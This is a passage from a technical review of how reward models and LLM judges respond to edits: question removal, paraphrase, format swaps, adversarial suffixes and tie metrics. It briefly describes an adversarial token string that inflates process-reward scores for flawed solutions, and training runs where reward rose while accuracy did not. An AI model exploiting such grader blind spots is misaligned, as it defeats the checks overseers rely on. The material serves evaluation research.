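Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes this insensitivity worse. Their results for ResNet-50 clearly support this, but those for DeiT-S, a vision transformer, don't really. After adversarial training, DeiT-S's average confidence in the triangle fell, and so did the share within 0.1 of the source. The share rose only with a looser margin of 0.3, and only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.76. The final images also kept visible traces of the source, so the walk had not got as far. Because the two architectures gave opposite results,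 the effect would have to be tested for in reward models.

### From pixels to text

Words, unlike pixels, can't change by tiny amounts. A language model turns each token into a vector, and one can compute the gradient of the reward with respect to that vector. But a small step at right angles to the gradient leads to a vector that matches no token, so the input is no longer text after one round of Level Set Traversal.

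Networks that process graphs pose a similar problem, since a link between two nodes either exists or doesn't. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make metamers by giving every possible link a number between 0 and 1. Before running the network, they round the highest numbers up to 1 and the rest down to 0, so it always processes a real graph. They then use a straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient as if the rounding had not happened, so the underlying numbers can change gradually until some links switch on or off. The resulting graphs were very different from the originals but produced nearly the same activations, and the differences between the graphs were larger for deeper layers.

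In principle, one could treat tokens like links in a graph. But each position in a text has about 128,000 options instead of two, and random tokens would break the rules of grammar, which have no equivalent for links. Unless the method also favoured fluent language, the result would almost certainly be gibberish with the right score.

That leaves two practical routes. One is to edit the text directly and rescore every version, which works with any reward model and needs no gradient. The other is to move through a space of representations and then turn the points back into text. No published study seems to have traced the indifference set of a language reward model by the second route, with Level Set Traversal or a similar method, but researchers have tried the separate pieces, mostly on other kinds of models.

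### Latent interpolation

Latent interpolation means moving in small steps between the representations of two inputs and reading the output along the way. Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022) used it in *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents* to explain the behavior of programs that learn to play games by trial and error. A typical question was what would have to change in a battle in the strategy game StarCraft II for the program to expect a better result.

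They first train an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses a game scene into a short vector z and a decoder that turns z back into a scene. At the same time, they train it to predict facts about the player from z, such as how much reward it expects. Given a scene to explain, they search the recorded games for the most similar scene in which the expected reward is different enough. Then they move from one vector to the other:

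z(α) = (1 − α) z(scene) + α z(neighbor)

They raise α from 0 towards 1 and stop at the first point where the predicted reward has changed by the required amount. Decoding that point gives a new scene, which is usually closer to the original than the recorded neighbor was. In StarCraft, the average number of features that differed from the original fell from 1,746 to 1,235. The method failed for about a third of the scenes, because the prediction didn't change enough until α reached 1, at the neighbor.

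Yeh and colleagues wanted to find the point where the output changes. The stretch before that point is more interesting for studying indifference, because the scene changes there while the output stays within the tolerance.

The usefulness of interpolation depends on where in the network it takes place. Final representations with the same score form a flat set, so if two responses tie, every point on the straight line between their final representations has the same score too, whatever the responses say. An auditor therefore learns nothing about the reward model from a constant score along this line. The straight lines that Balasubramanian and colleagues found are informative because they run between images and pass through the whole network. To learn something from interpolation, an auditor has to interpolate at an earlier layer or in the space of a separate autoencoder, or turn the interpolated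 points into text and score that text from scratch.

### Points that correspond to no input

The point halfway between the representations of "Canberra" and "Sydney" may not correspond to any possible text. Mishra and colleagues proved that nearly all points in a language model's activation space correspond to no text. The reward model will still score such a point, but that score doesn't assess any response, so it may mean nothing if a real response receives the same score.

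Yeh and colleagues decoded 4,176 points between pairs of real StarCraft scenes and checked the results by hand for mistakes, such as half-drawn units or a second copy of a building that can exist only once. Around a third of the decoded scenes had such mistakes, even though they had trained the decoder on exactly this kind of scene.

The most convincing check is to decode the point into text and score that text with the complete reward model. If the score is within the tolerance, two real texts tie, however they were found. If the score moves, the apparent tie held only for the points in between. Yeh and colleagues relied on their own network's prediction from z and did not run the game-playing program on the decoded scene.

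A second check measures how far a point lies from normal activations. It takes the distance to the nearest real representation and compares it with the usual distance between one real response and its nearest neighbor. Distance from the average of many real representations doesn't work for interpolation, because a midpoint is never farther from the average than the farther of its two endpoints, and is often closer.

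With an autoencoder, a third check is to decode a point, encode the result and decode it again. An abnormal scene tends to change between the two decodings, while a normal one stays almost the same. Yeh and colleagues chose a threshold for this difference using one set of hand-labeled scenes, and it correctly classified 95 per cent of another set. They also repaired points by moving z in the direction that reduces the difference, which cut the number of abnormal StarCraft scenes from 20 to 4. Some of that improvement is automatic, because the repair reduces the same difference that the threshold is based on.

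How the autoencoder is trained makes a larger difference. When it was trained only to reproduce scenes and the predictions were added afterwards, 69 scenes were abnormal even after repair. This suggests that an autoencoder for exploring a reward model should learn to predict the scores as well as reproduce the responses.

### Staying close to real responses

Tao, Du and Li (2025) came closest to doing this with a language reward model in *Limited Preference Data?*, although their goal was to generate more training data rather than to audit the model. They used a Llama model to compute a representation of each response in 1,000 pairs with human preferences, then trained an autoencoder to compress each representation into a vector of, typically, 16 numbers. Adding random noise to this vector and expanding it again gives a new representation, which serves as a variant of the original response.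 A variant of the preferred response keeps the label "preferred".

Their main theorem gives a limit on how much the noise can disturb a preference. For the best possible reward model r* of the kind they train,

gap between the variants ≥ gap between the originals − O(σ√d) − O(ε_rec)

where each gap is the score of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, σ is the size of the noise, d is the number of dimensions and ε_rec is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The O(·) terms hide constants. With σ = 0.1 and 16 dimensions, σ√d is 0.4. Pairs with a wide gap keep their order, but a pair that was almost tied can flip, and nobody would notice, because the label stays the same.

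In a test of the method, each reward model picked the best of 16 responses, and a separate Skywork reward model scored the picks. The average score was 1.43 with the original 1,000 pairs and 2.20 with eight times as much data from the autoencoder. Adding noise directly to the representations, without the autoencoder, gave only 1.46. Drawing new representations from a bell-shaped distribution gave 0.94, which was worse than adding no data. Noise with a tenth or a hundred times the best variance also gave clearly lower scores.

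These results fit the idea that representations near real responses carry usable information about preferences and that careless sampling produces misleading points. They don't show that any of the variants corresponds to a response. Tao and colleagues never turn the variants into text, which makes the method fast but means an auditor can't use it to see what two tied responses look like.

### Showing the results to people

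Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, combined a search through latent space with questions to a user. Their method, ReQueST, trains a reward model for an agent such as a simulated racing car. It generates imagined sequences of behavior, asks the user to label each moment as good, unsafe or neutral, and retrains the reward model on the answers. To generate a sequence τ, it maximizes

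J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here p(τ) is the probability of the sequence according to a model of the environment, and λ determines how much realism counts. J(τ) measures how useful the user's answer would be and has four versions. The first favors sequences to which several copies of the reward model assign different rewards. The second favors high predicted rewards, which can expose behavior that the model wrongly scores as good. The third favors low predicted rewards, to collect examples of unsafe behavior. The fourth favors sequences unlike any the user has already labeled.

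The best value of λ depended on the task. An intermediate value worked best for handwritten digits, while only fully realistic sequences worked for the racing car. In a simple navigation task, λ had to be zero. The researchers had designed that task so that the agent would later start next to a trap, in a place it had never visited and that realistic sequences never reached. With λ at zero, ReQueST learned to identify all the unsafe states, while agents that learned from ordinary experience failed 75 per cent of the time. A strict realism requirement can therefore exclude the inputs that a reward model scores wrongly.

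The users in these experiments were programs that knew the right answer. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise with real people, in a three-dimensional world where an agent has to collect apples without falling off the edge. Contractors rated 500 short simulated videos of random actions. The researchers then generated another 200 by following the gradient of the predicted reward back to the agent's actions, half towards high rewards and half towards low ones. The ratings took ten hours, and exploring the world to train the simulator took another 160. The resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average, and over all of training it fell off between 3 and 20 times less often than one that learned by ordinary trial and error. People can evidently give useful judgments of inputs generated by an optimizer, provided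 the simulator renders them well enough.

ReQueST looks for high and low rewards, not equal ones, but it wouldn't take much to change that. Reddy and colleagues mention that one could combine two goals, such as high reward and novelty. Replacing "high reward" with "a reward close to s" gives

J(τ) = −(r(τ) − s)² + μ × novelty(τ)

where μ sets the weight of novelty. The search would then return inputs that have almost the same score and differ as much as possible, and people could judge whether they are equally good. For text, an ordinary language model could supply p(τ), since it assigns a probability to every sentence. Neither of the two ReQueST studies tried this.

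One can also trace ties in people's perception instead of a model's. In *MAME* (2025), Kamao, Ono and colleagues changed a reference photo step by step in directions defined by a network's features, using a participant's answers after each step to set the size of the next change. Participants were less sensitive to changes in low-level features, such as fine texture, than to changes in high-level ones. A similar procedure for responses would need a different question, because readers can easily see that two answers differ and still find them equally good.

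## Which changes that matter does a reward model miss?

Level set traversal and similar methods first find inputs with equal scores, and someone then has to judge whether those inputs are equally good. It is easier to start with a correct response, change something its correctness depends on, and check whether the score falls. If it doesn't, the reward model has a blind spot for that change.

Most of these tests use mathematics, where one wrong number can make a solution incorrect. A tester can introduce an error into the solution, or change only the question so that the solution no longer answers it.

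### Taking the question away

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested four reward models in this way. Two are Skywork process reward models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The other two use Llama 3.1 as their base. One is a process reward model and the other an outcome reward model, which gives a single score to the whole solution. None of the four learned from pairs. Their training data label solutions as correct (z = 1) or incorrect (z = 0), and training minimizes

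−[z log r(x, y) + (1 − z) log(1 − r(x, y))]

The score r(x, y) is therefore an estimate of the probability that solution y to question x is correct.

The questions came from five mathematics datasets, ranging from school word problems (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench). A language model wrote 32 solutions to each question. Xu and colleagues then edited the reward model's input in six ways. They removed the question, swapped it for a different one, or replaced its numbers with random ones. They also deleted the first half of the solution, the last half, or everything except the final answer. For each edit, they measured how far the score moved in either direction.

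Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Cutting all the steps had the largest effect of the deletions. Replacing the numbers had the largest effect of the changes to the question, especially on GSM8K. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, not whether it solves the problem. All the score distributions they publish come from Skywork 1.5B, the smallest of the four models.

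They also used that model to rank groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 solutions to the same question, before and after each edit. For every group size, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was highest when they removed the question, and it rose as the groups got larger. Deleting the first half of each solution lowered the correlation much more than removing the question did, and swapping the question also lowered it noticeably.

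The last experiment was best-of-N sampling. The table gives the percentage of correct picks, averaged over four datasets, for the largest N tested with each model.

| Reward model | N | No selection | Full input | Question removed | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, process | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, process | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B, outcome | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
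| Llama 8B, process | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Selecting solutions with the Llama outcome model added 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it, so removing the question eliminated almost 30 per cent of the gain. Deleting the last half of every solution reduced the gain slightly less, leaving 32.6 per cent correct, so the question mattered about as much to this model as half the solution. Xu and colleagues call the loss from removing the question minor. That is true for the Skywork models, but they added only 2 or 3 points even with the question, because the policy was already good without selection.

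In the last column, swapping the question removed the whole benefit of selection for both Llama models and most of it for Skywork 7B. This is also hard to reconcile with the idea that reward models ignore the question, because then the swap would have changed nothing.

### What a steady score can mean

A solution often restates its question. Anyone who reads "First, Jeff walks 3 miles to work and 3 miles back" can guess most of the problem. A judge who sees only the solution y has to average over the questions x that it might be answering:

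P(correct | y) = Σ P(x | y) × P(correct | x, y)

If only one question is plausible given the solution, the sum has one term, and the judge should give the same score whether or not it sees the question. Even a perfect judge would then look like one that ignores the question.

A judge that can't see the question can't catch a solution that misreads it. If Jeff's work is 8 miles away, a solution that uses 3 miles gets the wrong answer even if its arithmetic is correct, and the error isn't visible from the solution alone. Replacing the numbers in the question creates this kind of mismatch, and doing so changed the scores. The results therefore fit a model that compares the question with the solution when it has both, and otherwise relies on the solution alone.

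Deleting all the steps gives better evidence for Xu and colleagues' conclusion. A correct final answer is still correct without the working, so a model that could solve the problem itself should give it about the same score. The large score changes suggest that these models depend heavily on the working, although a bare answer is also an unusual input for a model trained on full solutions.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, rely on the same overlap between prompts and responses. They trained a linear decoder to predict a prompt's representation from the response alone, and used the prediction error to measure how well the two match. For each of 300 human-preferred responses, a language model wrote a version with the same facts in a different style. The original had the lower prediction error in up to 87.7 per cent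 of cases. This is only indirect evidence that responses carry information about their prompts, because it compares two versions of a response and doesn't measure how much of the prompt can be recovered from either.

When a reward model is trained on pairs of responses, adding a constant to all its scores for one prompt doesn't change its preferences. Removing the question changes the prompt, so it can also change this constant. Suppose three responses score 5, 3 and 1 with the question. If they score 9, 7 and 5 without it, every score has moved by 4, but the model's preferences are the same. If they instead score 3.2, 3.1 and 3.3, the average change is only 1.4, yet the response that ranked last now ranks first. For these models, it is sounder to compare rankings, or the gaps between responses to the same prompt, than raw scores. The models that Xu and colleagues tested predict correctness,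 so their raw scores do have a fixed meaning.

### Eight edits, two reward models

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two 7-billion-parameter process reward models, one from Qwen and one from Skywork, on a broader set of eight edits. Four preserve the meaning of a solution and should not change its score. Three introduce an error or a mismatch and should lower the score a lot. The eighth removes the question. Tiwari and colleagues count this as damage too, although a model could reasonably give the same score without the question.

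GPT-4o wrote the edits and checked that each had its intended effect. The last two columns give the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Example | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Compute the sum" becomes "Add … together" | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | "so x = 3" becomes "which simplifies directly to x = 3" | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | "can be expressed as" becomes "is" | −0.01 | −0.04 |
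| Reordering within a step | "Josh now has 2 + 2 = 4 apples" comes before the explanation that he had two and got two more, instead of after it | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swapped question | The solution about Jeff's walk follows a question about the length of a rope | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changed numbers | The question now has 8 miles, but the solution still uses 3 | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Inserted false assumption | "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" | −0.78 | −0.15 |
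| Removed question | The reward model sees only the solution | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes in wording barely affect either model's scores. The real effect may be slightly larger than reported, because people reviewed, and could exclude, only the pairs whose score moved by more than 0.5.

The two models differ much more on errors. Changed numbers make the final answer wrong, so an ideal score would fall almost to zero. Qwen's score fell by 0.85 on average and Skywork's by about half as much. On false assumptions, Qwen's score fell by 0.78 on average, but Tiwari and colleagues found that many scores fell by the full point while a good number hardly moved. If every score had done one or the other, Qwen would have missed about 22 per cent of the false assumptions.

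Skywork's small response to false assumptions doesn't necessarily make it worse than Qwen, because the two models are built for different tasks. Skywork estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and the test uses its score for the last step. Qwen is meant to find the first wrong step, and the test uses its lowest score for any step. In the example, the solution states that a and b are greater than 20 and then continues. If the later steps never use that assumption, the final answer is still right, and a small drop in Skywork's score may be reasonable. The small drop is a failure only if the score is meant to check the reasoning rather than predict whether the answer is right.

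For swapped questions, the main text of *Reward Under Attack* contradicts its appendix table. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalizes the mismatch, with score changes peaking around −0.8, while Qwen mostly misses it. In the table, Qwen's average drop is larger. Skywork's mean change there is −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15 per cent of its changes could be −0.8 or lower. The table also lists the same mean and standard deviation for Skywork on removed questions, which might be a copying error. The best-of-N results from Xu and colleagues confirm that Skywork 7B reacts to swapped questions but don't show how strongly, so we can't conclude which model handles them better.

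Even without that row, the two models clearly miss different changes, so a tester who had examined only one would have been wrong about the other. Qwen hardly responds to a missing question but usually responds to a false assumption, while Skywork responds slightly more to the missing question.

A model that gave every solution 0.7 would have perfect results in the first four rows of the table, so steady scores under rewording don't show that a model can judge logic. Tiwari and colleagues go further and describe current process reward models as fluency detectors. That seems too strong for Qwen, because its scores fell so far for changed numbers and false assumptions. Their better evidence comes from training runs in which rewards rose while accuracy stayed near zero.

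Adding a short string of tokens can also raise the score of a flawed solution. One 100-token string, found by a search using eight flawed solutions, raised the average Skywork 1.5B score on eight others from 0.305 to 0.924. Such strings consisted mostly of formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". As with the goose and terrier images, a small addition made up for everything that was wrong. The same method raised the average by only 0.06 for Skywork 7B and lowered it by 0.04 for Qwen.

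### Do general-purpose reward models check the prompt?

The models in these experiments score mathematics. Researchers had already asked whether general-purpose reward models, which learn from human preferences about all sorts of requests, check the prompt.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, introduced a test called contrast instructions. Each item has two similar prompts with different right answers. One prompt asks for the three primary colors in subtractive color models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the other asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). The test has two parts:

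- Response consistency is the share of items in which the right answer to a prompt scores higher than the answer to the similar prompt.
- Instruction consistency is the share of items in which an answer scores higher under its own prompt than under the similar one.

Shen and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B reward models on pairs from four datasets. The models scored 53.6 per cent on response consistency and 49.4 on instruction consistency, where guessing gives 50. Three of the researchers, answering 100 items by majority vote, scored 82.8 and 81.7. Two fixes, one that replaced words in the training data with synonyms and one that averaged in the scores of similar training examples, raised the models' two scores only to 57.3 and 54.1.

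The first result is more serious because it comes from comparing two answers to the same prompt, which is what these models were trained to do. The second comes from comparing scores across prompts, so the free constants can push it towards 50 even if the model ranks the answers to each question correctly.

Newer models do much better on a related test. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took responses from a dataset of human ratings and scored each one under its own prompt and under four random prompts from the same dataset. Their six main reward models scored the response highest under its own prompt in 88 to 99 per cent of cases, where chance would give 20 per cent. A wrong prompt lowered the average score by 1.09 to 3.65 standard deviations.

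Three of the six models learned from pairs, so the free constant could distort these comparisons. To check, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced the response with a stock reply thanking the user for the question. The original prompt then won in only 19 to 21 per cent of cases, so the high figures come from the match between prompt and response rather than from prompts that raise the score of any response.

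Random prompts are an easy test because the mismatch is obvious, as when an answer about tax law appears under a request for a poem. With related prompts that ask for something else, the drop was smaller, at 1.08 to 2.55 standard deviations. For two models, part of that drop was unrelated to the response, since the original prompt also scored higher than the related ones more often than chance when paired with the stock reply. Contrast instructions are probably harder still, so the rise from 53.6 to over 88 per cent exaggerates the progress since 2023.

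A formatting mistake in the test setup can also create what looks like a blind spot. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left out the end-of-text marker, the drop in score for wrong prompts shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five main models that use the marker.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that training on pairs widens the score gap between the chosen and the rejected response while overlooking the prompt. This is plausible because both responses usually address the prompt, so a model can often pick the winner without checking whether either does. Lu and colleagues' decoder gives some support for this. It separated original responses from restyled ones but did no better than chance at telling chosen responses from rejected ones, so how well a response matched the prompt barely helped to predict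 which one was chosen.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested this more directly by training small reward models from the same base model, some on pairs of responses and others to predict the human rating of each response. At 1.7 billion parameters, a wrong prompt lowered the score by about 2.0 standard deviations in the models trained on pairs and by 2.8 in those trained on ratings. Training on pairs seems to make a model less sensitive to the prompt, but it evidently doesn't remove that sensitivity.

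One remedy is to reward the match explicitly. When Lu and colleagues added their match measure to the training loss, a 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark rose from 83.2 to 86.8 per cent. They had to switch the measure off for some pairs, because a refusal to help with a dangerous request can look off-topic even when it is the better response.

### Language models as judges

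Many developers now ask an ordinary language model to judge responses instead of training a reward model. The same kind of test works on these judges, and testers can also vary the judges' instructions about what to look for.

Judges are fairly good at noticing a broken step in a mathematical solution. *C2-Faith*, a 2026 benchmark, takes solutions of at least five steps, all of which people have marked as correct, and has a language model rewrite one step near the middle so that it looks plausible but doesn't follow. All three judges caught 79.8 per cent of these changes, and at least one judge missed each of the others.

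A judge did far worse in a medical test by Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* used conversations about health for which clinicians had written the criteria for a good answer. For each of 493 conversations, a language model wrote one answer meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reversed its verdict as expected in only 37.7 per cent of the pairs. When the researchers kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8 per cent of cases for answers written by Gemma and 32.2 per cent for those by Llama.

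Giving the same verdict on an answer and its opposite is a serious failure in a judge, but flaws in the test may explain some of these cases. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous criteria and badly constructed answers may have contributed. The model that wrote the answers has only 7 billion parameters, and if it didn't satisfy a criterion when asked to, failing both versions was correct. The judge is also small and fairly old, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest judges available now.

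Bagaria and colleagues found a possible explanation in the criteria. A classifier that saw only the text of a criterion, not the answer, predicted the judge's verdict better than chance. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, which would make even a perfect judge's verdicts partly predictable. But difficulty can't explain why a verdict stays the same when the answer changes from meeting a criterion to violating it.

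Judges can also miss a change because they rely on what they learned in training more than on their instructions. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes tests in which researchers replace the reference answer that the judge is supposed to grade against. Judges often failed to follow the new reference when it conflicted with what they had learned. These judges didn't follow instructions, but they may still be able to recognize a wrong answer, since a judge may reject a false reference because it has learned the correct answer.

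## Does the score hold still between equally good responses?

A reward model can also fail in the opposite way, by giving different scores to equally good responses. Testers check for this by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a correct answer or the format of its last line.

Tiwari and colleagues found that rewording a mathematical solution barely changed the scores of two process reward models. Scores from general-purpose reward models are much less stable.

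### Same meaning, different ranking

Wu and colleagues built reWordBench by applying 28 transformations to the pairs in RewardBench, where one response is known to be better. Some transformations follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of a text. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases or translation into Spanish and back. The rest apply to only one kind of task, such as renaming the variables in a program. Wu and colleagues tested ten models from the top of the RewardBench ranking and counted how often each still favored the better response.

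These are some of the results for one of them, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model.

| Transformation | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random Twitter handle at the end | 92 | 90 |
| Typos from neighboring keys | 91 | 87 |
| Paraphrase | 91 | 75 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90 | 59 |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95 | 73 |
| Comment "# bad" on every line of both programs | 93 | 93 |
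| "# bad" in the right program, "# good" in the wrong one | 93 | 22 |
| The other program pasted in where it never runs | 93 | 15 |

Swapping the answer formats gives the clearest evidence of a hidden preference. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the final answer is always in a box in the right solution and under the heading "# Answer" in the wrong one. Wu and colleagues exchanged the two formats without changing the mathematics. Suppose the box is worth f points more than the heading, and the right solution leads by q points on everything else. The model ranks the original pair correctly if q + f > 0 and the swapped pair correctly if q − f > 0. The fall in accuracy is therefore the share of pairs with q between −f and f, where the format outweighs everything else. For this model, that share was more than a fifth.

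A 20-billion-parameter model from InternLM scored 94 per cent before the swap and 95 after it, so reward models don't have to work this way.

Some of the other transformations are less fair tests. One encodes the prompt in a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, and a person who couldn't read the cipher would do badly too. A language model writes the paraphrases, and it may drop the detail that made one response better. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of the paraphrases by hand.

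The accuracy figures can also hide instability. For a model named QRM, adding the useless comment "# bad" to every line of both programs raised accuracy from 70 to 91 per cent. This looks like an improvement, but it means the comment changed many of the model's rankings. If a transformation moves both scores by the same large amount, the ranking doesn't change, and neither does the accuracy. Wu and colleagues found many such shifts in the raw scores, and they treat the loss of accuracy as a lower bound on the problem.

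### Training the scores to agree

Their remedy is to penalize a reward model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. They trained on responses with human ratings, so the loss for a response y with rating s and paraphrase ỹ is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term pulls the score towards the rating, and the second pulls the two scores together. They set α to 10. The table compares this model with one trained on the first term alone, with results averaged over all transformations.

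| Category | Standard, original text (%) | Standard, transformed (%) | With penalty, original text (%) | With penalty, transformed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

In both chat categories, the penalty roughly halved the fall in accuracy from original to transformed text. But the penalized model was less accurate on the original text in all four categories. In safety it was also less accurate on the transformed text, so its smaller fall there isn't much of an improvement.

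The penalty helped less with paraphrases than one might expect. In difficult chat, the drop after paraphrasing shrank only from 6.6 to 6.4 points, and in reasoning it grew slightly. Most of the benefit came on transformations the model had never seen in training. Perhaps the penalty makes the model rely less on surface wording in general, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this.

The penalized model also did better in best-of-64 sampling. A language-model judge preferred the responses it selected to those the standard model selected in up to 59 per cent of cases. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the figure was 57 or 58 per cent, so a bias toward long answers doesn't explain the result.

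This approach depends on paraphrases that really are as good as the original. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, get their ties in another way. They take two answers to one question and attach both to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now of any use, so the pair counts as a tie, however much the answers differ in length, tone or format. If Δ is the score gap, the loss for a tied pair is

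−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

which is smallest at Δ = 0. Nobody has to list the irrelevant features in advance.

Training on ties alone would teach a reward model to give every response the same score. CROME, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, therefore also uses pairs in which one answer is better. To create them, a language model names the qualities that matter for each question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The reward model trains on these pairs with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

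With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, CROME raised accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1 to 85.5 per cent. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs to the training data, reached 83.5 per cent. A version of CROME that reads both responses together and picks one beat its rivals on 21 of the 23 transformations that Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt from reWordBench. Its accuracy was 19.8 per cent lower on the transformed text than on the original, compared with 21.5 per cent lower for RRM. So most of CROME's lead over RRM on transformed text comes from its higher accuracy on the original text, and only a little from its smaller drop.

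Every kind of tie tested gave better results than using no ties. Ties made with the unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content, while keeping the worse answer's original style, worked better.

### Measuring both kinds of error

Viswanathan and colleagues report specificity, the share of equally good pairs whose scores are within ε of each other, because accuracy on pairs where one response is better doesn't measure whether equally good responses get similar scores. They also report discriminative ability, the chance that the better of two responses scores higher by more than ε.

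Their Wimbledon question shows how to compute them. It has six right candidate answers and two wrong ones, which gives 12 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and 16 pairs of equally good answers (15 pairs of right answers and one pair of wrong answers).

With ε = 3, Skywork V1 gets 10 of the 12 unequal pairs right, a discriminative ability of 83.3 per cent. Both failures involve Robert Farah, a correct answer that scored below one wrong answer, Jack Sock, and only 2.6 points above the other, Martina Hingis.

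ArmoRM, with ε = 0.008, gets 7 of the 12 right, or 58.3 per cent. Its specificity is even lower, because only 3 of the 16 equal pairs tie. One is the pair of wrong answers, and the other two are doubles teams: Hsieh Su-wei with Barbora Strýcová, and Juan Sebastián Cabal with Farah. Viswanathan and colleagues report a specificity of 25 per cent for Skywork V1, although their published, rounded scores give a slightly lower figure.

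### Why a perfect ranking isn't enough

A reward model can rank every better response above every worse one and still have a specificity of zero. To show this, Viswanathan and colleagues assume that worth comes in whole steps, such as wrong, acceptable and excellent, and that each step adds the same amount to the score. They also add noise η to the score, which stands for everything irrelevant that affects it. In units of one step, η is equally likely to take any value between −½ and ½.

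The noise in the score is always smaller than one step in quality, so a better response always scores higher. But two equally good responses almost never tie unless scores within some tolerance count as equal, and using a tolerance has a drawback.

Let t be the difference in noise between two responses. It ranges from −1 to 1, and its probability density is 1 − |t|, a triangle that peaks at 0.

A response that is one step better leads by 1 + t. It fails to lead by more than ε when t ≤ ε − 1. That corner of the triangle has base ε and height ε, so its area is ε²/2, and

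discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

Two equally good responses differ by t, so they fail to tie when t is above ε or below −ε. Those are two corners with base and height 1 − ε, and their areas add up to (1 − ε)². Therefore

specificity = 1 − (1 − ε)² = ε(2 − ε)

The average of discriminative ability and specificity is ½ + ε − ¾ε². It is highest when the tolerance ε is 2/3, where discriminative ability is 7/9, specificity is 8/9 and the average is 5/6.

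Rounding each score to the nearest step would make both measures perfect, because the noise never moves a score past the halfway point between steps. This requires knowing where the steps are and having noise that is never too large. If the noise follows a bell curve, some scores end up on the wrong side. For example, if there are two levels of worth, separated by twice the standard deviation of the noise, raw scores with no tolerance rank 92 per cent of unequal pairs correctly. With a cutoff halfway between the levels, this falls to 71 per cent because many pairs now tie, while specificity rises from 0 to 73 per cent.

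Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the average of the two measures still improves for any tolerance smaller than a step. But an average gives a lost ranking the same weight as a gained tie, so a developer who mostly cares about catching wrong answers may not accept that tradeoff.

### Sorting scores into clusters

In practice nobody knows where the steps are, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them from the scores. Their method, reward clustering, needs no extra training. It works on a batch of responses to the same prompt:

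1. Score each response.
2. Run the reward model four times with dropout, which switches off a random 2 per cent of the network's units, and measure how much each score varies.
3. For each pair of responses, compute the probability that their scores lie within a distance Δ of each other.
4. Group the responses so that, within each group, this probability is above a threshold p* for every pair.
5. Replace the scores with whole numbers, in the order of the groups' average scores.

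Step 3 treats each score as a bell curve. If the gap between two scores is g, and their variances add up to s², the probability is

Φ((Δ − g)/s) − Φ((−Δ − g)/s)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. For Skywork V1, Δ is 10 and p* is 0.8. If s is 3, two responses with a gap of 6 have a probability of 91 per cent and can share a group. With a gap of 8 it is 75 per cent, and they can't.

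Because every pair in a group has to pass, a chain of small gaps can't join two distant scores. But with scores of 0, 6 and 12, the middle response can join only one of its neighbors, so one gap of 6 disappears and the other becomes a full step.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested this on Ties, the RewardBench 2 subset of questions with several right answers. They rescaled the scores for each prompt and treated two scores as tied if they differed by at most a tenth of the spread. The last two columns show how often every right answer scored above every wrong one.

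| Reward model | Discrimination, raw → clustered (%) | Specificity, raw → clustered (%) | All right above all wrong, raw (%) | All right above all wrong, clustered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 99.0 | 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 88.2 | 67.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 83.3 | 35.3 |
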